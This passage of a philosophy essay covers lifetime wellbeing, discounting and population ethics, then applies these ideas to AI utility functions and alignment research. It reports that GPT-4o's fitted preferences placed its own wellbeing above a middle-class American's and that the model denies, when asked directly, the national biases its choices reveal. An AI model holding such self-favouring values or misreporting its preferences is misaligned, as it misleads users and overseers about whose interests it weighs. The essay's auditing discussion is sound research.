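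A sum can allow for the judgement that an improving life is better than a declining one if it gives more weight to wellbeing late in life. Velleman thinks this is the wrong explanation. Suppose we offer a politician ten years of success, either in his thirties or in his fifties, and tell him nothing else. Velleman expects him to be indifferent until he learns that the late success would be the culmination of a long struggle and the early one would come before a downfall. So the value of the good decade depends on what happens in the rest of his life, which the principle of temporal good rules out.

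Velleman's more radical example compares two lives that are equally good at each moment. In one, ten unhappy years of marriage end in divorce and a happy second marriage. In the other, the first marriage becomes happy after ten bad years. Velleman thinks the life with the lasting marriage may be better, because its bad years were the foundation of the later happiness and were not wasted. If he is right, we can't calculate how good a life is from wellbeing at each time, even if we take account of the order.

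The stipulation that the moments are equally good is hard to keep in mind, since someone who has saved her marriage will probably be proud of it. Broome could also reply that completing a project can make the earlier work on it good for a person at the time, as he allows in *Weighing Lives*. Cullity tests this reply on Nelson Mandela, whose life seems better because he triumphed over his imprisonment. The reply implies that prison was less bad for Mandela while he was there than it appears. Cullity finds this hard to accept, and suspects that we would be inferring how good the years were from how good the life was. Velleman similarly argues that we may say later happiness made up for a youth of hardship, but we don't say it made the youth any better.

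These examples count against adding wellbeing across times, but not against adding it across people. Harsanyi's theorem requires only a coherent ranking of whole lives for each person, however we arrive at it. But a prioritarian who hoped to measure wellbeing by adding up healthy years could no longer do so. Broome is less committed to adding within lives than across people, and Cullity reports that Broome offers adding within lives only as a "default theory".

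Some philosophers separate the value of a life from the value of its moments even more sharply. MacLean, in *Longevity*, denies that a full life would have been more valuable without a wretched toothache several decades ago. Bramble likewise thinks that one more mild headache makes no difference to a life, though he allows that a great many might make it worse. So he can't say that an extra headache never makes a difference, however many came before it, because then a great many would make no difference either.

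### Inequality at a time and over a lifetime

Each order of adding up also leaves out a kind of inequality. Suppose there are three societies, each with one young person and one old person alive at any time.

| | Levels in youth and old age | Levels at any time | Lifetime totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranks | Some people have 1 and 1, others 2 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 2 and 4 |
| Golden old age | Everyone has 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 3 each |
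| Level lives | Everyone has 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 3 each |

If we value times first, fixed ranks and golden old age are equally good, because in both societies one person is at 1 and another at 2 at every moment. We then miss that some people in fixed ranks are worse off all their lives. If we value lives first and add up the wellbeing in each, golden old age and level lives are equally good, because everyone's total is 3. We then miss the inequality between young and old in golden old age.

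Most egalitarians have cared about equality between whole lives. The philosopher Dennis McKerlie argued that inequality between people at the same time can matter too. On one view he described, the "simultaneous segments view", we should minimise the sum of the inequalities that exist at each time, so past inequality gives us no reason to compensate anyone now. Someone who cares about both kinds of inequality can't accept either order of adding up, across times first or across people first, without some adjustment.

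McKerlie (2001), in *Dimensions of Equality*, finds these concerns easier to defend as priority for the badly off than as equality. We could take the square root of each person's wellbeing at each time and add up the results. A level life then scores 2.45, and a life with a golden old age scores 2.41. This sum makes both times and lives separable, so it also gives no value to longevity. And it ranks the level life higher even if only one person exists, so the difficulty that Otsuka and Voorhoeve raised with Anandi's treatment arises again within a single life.

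The view is most convincing for suffering. If two patients are in pain, it seems right to treat the one in more pain now, regardless of whose childhood was happier. *Health(care) and the temporal subject* defends judging some of the central aims of health care moment by moment for similar reasons. But relieving the worse pain usually also does more good, so our judgement about the two patients doesn't clearly show that inequality at a time is bad.

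### Discounting and population

Economists often give less weight to what happens later. They multiply the value of each time by a discount factor $\delta_t$, which shrinks as $t$ gets later:

$$V = \delta_1 v(c_1) + \delta_2 v(c_2) + \dots + \delta_T v(c_T).$$

Discounting wellbeing in this way presupposes that times are separable. The formula multiplies each time's value by a discount factor, so each time must have its own value, and those values together must determine the value of the whole. In Broome's example, the short and long lives have equal value at every time, so under the formula they have equal value overall, whatever the discount factors are.

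Discounting wellbeing is different from discounting goods such as rice. The usual formula for the rate at which to discount goods comes from Frank Ramsey:

$$r = \rho + \eta g.$$

Here $g$ is the growth rate of consumption per person, and $\eta$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If $g$ is 1.5% and $\eta$ is 2, we should discount goods by 3% a year simply because later people will be richer. Only $\rho$, the *pure* rate, discounts wellbeing itself. At a pure rate of 1%, a unit of wellbeing a century from now counts for about 0.37 of a unit today.

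Broome thinks that, on balance, the arguments count against pure discounting. Since we could freeze an embryo, the same person could live either now or a century from now. Even if her life would go equally well at either time and nobody else would be affected, discounting implies that the later date is worse, although it is worse for no one. Broome doesn't think this will persuade a committed discounter, who can make an exception for such cases. But an additive theorist can't make that exception, because it violates the principle of personal good.

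Discounters also have to account for the past. If a single ranking applies at all times and gives later lives less weight, it gives earlier lives more. At 1% a year, a life three thousand years ago would count for about nine trillion times as much as the same life today. Kenneth Arrow avoided this by making value relative to the time of judgement, so that we may favour people near us in time as parents favour their children. But our position in time changes, while parents keep the same children. A government could therefore rightly adopt the best policy in 2020 while knowing that by 2023 the same policy would rightly count as a mistake.

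The best argument for discounting is that without it we may owe enormous sacrifices to the many generations who would benefit. Broome answers that the people making the sacrifices are probably poorer than those who would gain, so giving enough priority to the worse off reduces what we owe without discounting.

Ramsey's formula for the discount rate depends on an ethical assumption even when the pure rate is zero. Broome derives the rate from a value function that multiplies the wellbeing of an average consumer at each time by the number of people alive, then adds up the results over time with discount factors. Without the factors, this is complete utilitarianism. He hasn't proved that only this function leads to the rate, but he is fairly sure that no significantly different one does. If he is right, economists who use the rate are committed to the view that replacing a person is as good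 as extending her life, and to rejecting average utilitarianism and any critical level above zero. This matters for climate policy because a warmer climate will cut many lives short and change how many people are born.

Broome himself combines longevity with separable times by subtracting each life's neutral level at a definite date. He would subtract it at the person's creation and spread it over the early part of her life, since people become persons gradually. This might explain why many of us think it worse for a young adult to die than a baby. Suppose that a life has four stages with a wellbeing of 5 in each, and that the neutral level is 14, subtracted equally from the first two stages. A life that ends after one stage is worth 5 − 7 = −2, and one that ends after two is worth 10 − 14 = −4. But the explanation works only if the amount subtracted in each early stage is greater than the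 wellbeing in that stage. A happy life that ends in early adulthood then makes the world worse than if that person had never lived.

Economists could also discount whole lives by date of birth, which doesn't require times to be separable. A longer life would then count for more. But almost any large policy changes who is born, so they would still need to decide how good it is to add a life, and at what level of wellbeing adding one is neutral. Broome concludes that a theory of discounting requires a position on the ethics of population.

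## What a utility function would mean as an AI's moral objective

Anyone who builds an AI system to make decisions that affect people has to decide how it will weigh one person's good against another's, present people against future ones, and safe results against risky ones, or its training will settle these questions by accident. A utility function seems a compact way to record the answers, but "the AI's utility function" can mean three different things. Suppose a hospital's AI system has a function that assigns 0 to losing a leg, 0.7 to a stiff knee and 1 to full recovery.

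- *A summary of preferences.* The system chooses the stiff knee over an operation if the chance of full recovery is below 70%, and the operation if the chance is higher.
- *A representation of betterness.* The stiff knee is exactly as good for the patient as a 70% chance of full recovery and a 30% chance of losing the leg.
- *A measure of good.* The patient's wellbeing with the stiff knee is seven-tenths of the way from its level without the leg to its level after full recovery.

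A developer can check whether the function summarises the system's preferences by recording its choices, but those choices don't show what is good for patients. If the stiff knee is really as good as a 90% chance of recovery, the system will still consistently recommend operations with an 80% chance, which are worse for patients than keeping the stiff knee. Two developers could also agree that 0.7 represents what is better for the patient but disagree about how much good it measures, like the utilitarian and the prioritarian who ranked the surgeon's options the same way.

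Making the function the system's *objective* adds the claim that the system should always do whatever ranks highest. Someone who agrees with Foot that you may not run over one person to rescue five others will reject that claim, even if the function is accurate.

### Language models whose choices fit a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted utility functions to the choices of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer. Because a model's answers vary, they gave each outcome an average utility and a variance, choosing the values that best predicted how often the model picks one outcome over another. The predicted chance that it picks the first of two outcomes is $\Phi(d/s)$, where $d$ is the first outcome's average utility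 minus the second's, $s$ is the square root of the sum of the two variances, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. If both variances are 0.5 and the first outcome's average utility is one unit higher, the formula predicts that the model will pick it about 84% of the time.

A function of this kind predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes. As models grew, the utility of a gamble also came closer to the probability-weighted average utility of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires. But some of the values in these functions were disturbing. The function for OpenAI's GPT-4o gave one life in Japan about the same utility as ten in the United States, and gave GPT-4o's own wellbeing more utility than that of a middle-class American.

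GPT-4o's ranking can be nearly coherent and still be a terrible guide to what is better, because the reverse of any coherent ranking of prospects is also coherent. The reversed ranking is still complete and transitive, it still satisfies independence and continuity, and its utility function is the original multiplied by −1. A model that preferred every harm to the corresponding benefit could therefore pass every test of coherence. If betterness is coherent, failing these tests shows that a ranking is wrong somewhere, but passing them rules out only incoherence.

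Larger models' utility functions also resemble one another more closely. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this is because developers train the models on overlapping text. The resemblance therefore may not be a sign that the models are converging on the truth.

The functions can also conflict with the principle of personal good in less obvious ways. To compare lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves in which the utility of saving $N$ lives is $a \ln N + b$. If 100 people are in equal danger and a system ranks gambles by the expectation of such a curve, a gamble with an even chance of saving one person or all 100 ranks equal to saving ten for certain, since the average of $\ln 1$ and $\ln 100$ is $\ln 10$. But if the people saved are chosen at random, the gamble gives each person a 50.5% chance of survival, while saving ten gives each only 10%.

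Mazeika and colleagues propose changing such preferences directly. They moved one model's preferences towards those of a simulated citizens' assembly, with members based on US census data, and report that this reduced the model's political bias. This may well be an improvement, but it only replaces the model's preferences with a simulation of people's preferences, and people can also prefer what is worse.

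### Whether a model has one utility function

Other researchers doubt that the fitted function describes even the model's preferences. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to make the same kinds of choice with no task, or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The task left the broad order of the 50 outcomes intact but changed the rates at which a model traded one outcome for another by a median factor of 2.47. A change of that size would turn a rate of ten lives to one into roughly 25 to one or four to one. When the models ranked 15 countries, the task affected the smallest model's answers least and Claude Sonnet 4.6's most. A more capable model's choices may therefore fit a utility function better within one task but vary more between tasks.

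Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. The utility functions they fitted to models' choices predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked seven models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. Other language models, which didn't know which outcome was at stake, preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, about chance. The models could have done better, because work written with an added instruction to try hard was preferred 76.8% of the time. A function that predicts a model's answers about outcomes may therefore be a poor guide to what the model will do to bring them about, though the experiment covers only the quality of writing.

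Numerical answers have a similar problem. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines whether a single stable utility in dollars could produce a model's judgements. If so, a model that values one flight at $300 and another at $220 should name $80 as fair compensation for taking the worse one. As the title indicates, the judgements are not consistent in this way.

If these critics are right, a developer can't infer a system's moral objective from its answers, because there may be no single objective behind them. But inconsistent answers from a system don't show that a utility function can't represent betterness.

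### A 51% chance of doubling all good

Developers could ignore a system's existing preferences and tell it to produce as much good as possible, but they would still have to choose a scale for measuring good. Suppose the system can accept a gamble with a 51% chance of doubling all the good in the world and a 49% chance of losing it all. We can assign 1 to the present amount and 0 to losing everything.

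| What the system maximises | Value of refusing | Value of accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Expected good | 1 | 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 |
| Expected square root of good | 1 | 0.51 × √2 = 0.72 |

A system that maximises expected good accepts the gamble, and one that maximises the expected square root of good refuses it. Both rankings are coherent, and they order certain outcomes the same way, because a larger amount of good has a larger square root. So a developer could not tell the two systems apart by testing them only on riskless choices.

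The difference grows if the offer is repeated. A system that accepts ten times in a row has about a 0.12% chance of ending with 1,024 times as much good and otherwise loses everything, but its expected good still rises to 1.22 times the starting amount. The square-root system would accept a single offer only if the chance of doubling were above 71%.

Bernoulli's hypothesis is that if the numbers are amounts of good, a rational system must maximise their expectation. A developer who relies on it has taken a side in a moral dispute. Broome defines amounts of good in a way that makes the hypothesis true automatically, but the developer then has to judge whether any future is good enough to count as twice as good as the present.

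It also matters where the extra good would come from. Suppose that a win would double every existing person's wellbeing, measured by expectational utility. Accepting the gamble is then the better prospect for each of them, so by the principle of personal good it is better overall. Now suppose that a win would instead create a second population, as large and as well off as the first. Existing people would gain nothing and face a 49% chance of losing everything, but total utilitarians who set the neutral level at 0 must still accept the gamble.

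The square-root rule requires another moral judgement, because its answers depend on where zero is. The calculation above put zero at the loss of all good. If we put it 20 units lower, at some world full of suffering, the present is worth 21 and the gamble leads to 22 or 20. The expected square root is then about 4.5835 if the system accepts and 4.5826 if it refuses, so the rule now favours accepting. A system that maximises expected good gives the same answer wherever zero is.

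### Combining objectives with different discount rates

Developers often train a system by *reinforcement learning*, in which it receives a numerical reward for each action and learns to maximise the total, usually with later rewards discounted. An ordinary reward function is *Markovian*, meaning that the reward depends only on the present situation and the action. Pitis (2023) proved in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* that no Markovian reward function can consistently combine objectives that have different discount rates.

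Pitis's example is an agent who can either work or play on each day. Playing earns 0.5, and the value of play halves with each day of delay. Working earns 0.3, and the value of work falls by only a tenth per day. Adding the two objectives gives these totals:

| Plan | Value of play | Value of work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
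| Play twice, then work forever | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same rewards, so playing for one more day again looks best. The agent therefore ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

The theorem assumes that each objective and their combination satisfy the expected utility axioms, and that the combination ranks two prospects equally whenever every objective does. It also assumes *dynamic consistency*, meaning that today's ranking of tomorrow's plans matches tomorrow's ranking. Each objective must make some difference to the combined ranking, and the method of combining must work for any set of objectives.

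1. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value is a weighted sum of the objectives, and the weights are the same in every situation.
2. Seen from today, tomorrow's play counts at 0.5 of its weight and tomorrow's work at 0.9 of its weight.
3. For today's ranking of tomorrow's plans to match tomorrow's, both weights must shrink by the same factor. But 0.5 and 0.9 are different factors, so no single reward function can meet all the conditions.

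The solution is to let the weights depend on the past. After one day of play, the agent gives play a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing for one more day before working is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent keeps to the plan. A system can do this by storing one extra number for each objective.

This repair leaves open the rate at which to discount the combined value, which Pitis calls a normative question. It also lets the agent's values on the first day determine its choices on every later day. Pitis thinks later generations should not have to carry out their ancestors' preferences, and suggests letting the influence of past values fade, which gives up some consistency.

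Language models may already have the procrastinator's problem. Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o $1,000 now or a larger sum in up to five years, and found that its choices closely followed a *hyperbolic* curve, on which the discount rate falls as the delay grows. People who discount this way tend to reverse their plans as the time for action approaches. Adding the work and play objectives together has a similar effect. A benefit that counted equally in both would lose 30% of its value over the first day, and the daily loss would then shrink towards 10%.

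The theorem is less of a problem for a function that represents goodness. People may be more impatient for play than for work, but if wellbeing matters equally whenever it occurs, as Broome is inclined to think, every objective has the same discount rate and the conflict disappears. Pitis makes a similar point about an objective rate of time preference. The Probability Agreement Theorem is also a much bigger problem for combining people's preferences than for goodness.

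To address the limits of ordinary rewards, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest using *reward machines*, which keep track of past events, for preferences that extend over time. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, combine people's preferences about single decisions, so they don't need discount rates. That is enough for a system that answers separate questions, but Pitis's question still applies to a system that carries out long plans for several people.

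### How a common scale changes the total

AI researchers have also drawn on Harsanyi to justify adding up people's utilities. The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* argues that an AI meant to benefit everyone should put people's utility functions on a common scale and add them. CEV, or "coherent extrapolated volition", is a proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. The post argues that any other rule could lead the AI to choose one option when everyone prefers another. It also warns that twice as much utility is not "twice as much goodness".

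In the discussion below the post, one reader raised the *utility monster*, an imaginary being who gets far more utility from resources than anyone else. The author replied that we could multiply the monster's utilities by a small number. Harsanyi's theorem allows this but doesn't specify the number, so our choice decides how much the monster gets.

Another reader imagined one agent who wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another who wants to turn it into staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. An AI that must leave neither agent worse off than if they fought would have to toss a coin, since choosing either material outright gives one agent nothing. It would rank the coin toss above both of its results, as Diamond did, and so violate the axioms.

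The same freedom over scales affects systems that researchers are now building. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, asked 26 people from academic communities to compare possible results of a system for allocating donor hearts. Each result had six features:

- the average number of life years gained per heart
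- one-year survival on the waiting list
- the share of patients who get a transplant within a year
- the transplant rate for patients from poor communities
- the transplant rate for patients who are hard to match for biological reasons
- the distance that hearts travel

After each person had made about 40 comparisons, the researchers estimated how much weight that person gave to each feature. These weights correctly predicted 76% of ten further answers. The researchers averaged the weights and trained a system to maximise the result, which they describe as maximising utilitarian social welfare.

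A person's comparisons determine only the ratios between her weights, so, as the researchers note, averaging people's weights requires a common scale. The choice of scale can change the answer. The researchers made the squares of each person's weights add up to 1, but they note that they could have made the weights themselves add up to 1 instead.

Suppose Ann cares only about life years and Bob cares equally about all six features. Ann's single weight is 1 whether the squares of each person's weights must add up to 1 or the weights themselves must. Bob's weights are 0.41 each under the first rule and 0.17 each under the second. If a policy improves life years by a tenth of the scale and worsens each of the other five features by a tenth, Ann gains 0.1. Bob loses 0.16 under the first rule, so the policy lowers their total. He loses only 0.07 under the second, so the policy raises it. Scaling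 by squares gives more influence to people who care about many things, and utilitarianism doesn't imply that they should have it.

How much this matters depends on which options are compared. In simulations based on 2019 data, the trained system did better than current US policy on every feature except distance, so most sets of weights would favour it. The choice is closer between the trained system and a simpler rule that gives each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in life years. The simpler rule gained more life years per heart (10.21 against 10.10), but the trained system gave transplants to more of the patients from poor communities (66.2% against 60.8%), so which is better depends on the weights.

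A deeper problem is that the 26 people gave opinions about how a transplant system should perform. Harsanyi's theorem, applied to goodness, instead sums the amounts of good for each person, and the patients have the most at stake. Averaging opinions may be a fair way to choose a policy, but calling the average "utilitarian" wrongly suggests that it measures people's wellbeing.

Wojtowicz and colleagues make the designer's choices more explicit. They cite Harsanyi to justify maximising a weighted sum of people's utilities, and let the designer choose the weights and set a minimum utility for each person. Protecting someone who would otherwise fall below the minimum has the same effect as increasing that person's weight.

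They also show that the most common way of training language models on human judgements doesn't maximise a sum of utilities. Under their assumptions, a model trained on people's pooled comparisons of answers behaves on average as if, for each question, it picked one of those people at random and answered as that person would. Suppose nine people each gain 1 from an answer and a tenth loses 20. The total is −11, so a utilitarian would reject the answer, but a model that follows a randomly chosen person would give it 90% of the time.

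Even the utilities in such studies may contain a hidden choice of scale. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' model of choice, picking one option over another 88% of the time corresponds to a utility difference of 2, and picking it 73% of the time corresponds to a difference of 1. Unless the designer rescales the numbers, decisive people count for more than hesitant ones, even though hesitating between two treatments doesn't make the difference between them less important to the patient.

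### Values in words instead of a function

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues objected in 2024 to aligning AI with preferences. They argued that a utility function can't represent values that people are unable to weigh precisely against each other, that rational agents need not obey expected utility theory, and that the theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. They recommended that an AI system follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects negotiate these standards.

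Their complaint about silence holds for a function that summarises preferences, but has less force against one that represents betterness. A ranking of outcomes by how good they are already excludes a preference for cruelty, because someone had to make moral judgements to produce it. The point about values that resist weighing applies to goodness too. If betterness is incomplete, even an accurate objective would leave some choices unsettled, and a negotiated standard for the system's role would be a reasonable way to settle them.

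Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) extend this criticism in *Full-Stack Alignment*. A ranking records that someone puts honesty above convenience, but not that she values honesty because it makes trust possible. It also can't distinguish a lasting value from an addiction, since both affect what people choose. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would represent such reasons and distinctions explicitly, but they admit that these models are still mostly theoretical.

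The lack of reasons matters most in new situations. The axioms extend a ranking from some prospects to mixtures of them, as they did from the stiff knee to physiotherapy, but they can't rank a kind of outcome that nobody has considered. For that, a system needs the reasons for the earlier rankings. Utility functions are therefore better suited to checking and combining moral judgements than to replacing them.

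AI companies' published statements of how their models should behave don't contain a function to maximise. Edelman and colleagues classify OpenAI's Model Spec, and the written principles used in a training method called Constitutional AI, as "values-as-text", meaning values expressed in ordinary language that the model has to interpret. These documents can require honesty and care without fixing how much harm would justify a lie, so they don't commit the model to a complete ranking. Edelman and colleagues think this vagueness causes problems. For example, automated moderators applying a rule against slurs have banned members of minorities who were reclaiming those slurs.

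A model whose values are written in words can still make definite trade-offs. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o may deny, if asked directly, that it prefers one country's people to another's, although its choices imply that it values one life in one country as much as ten in another. Fitted utility functions can't show a developer which outcomes are better, but they are useful for auditing because they can reveal when a model that claims equal concern for everyone chooses as if some lives counted for much less.
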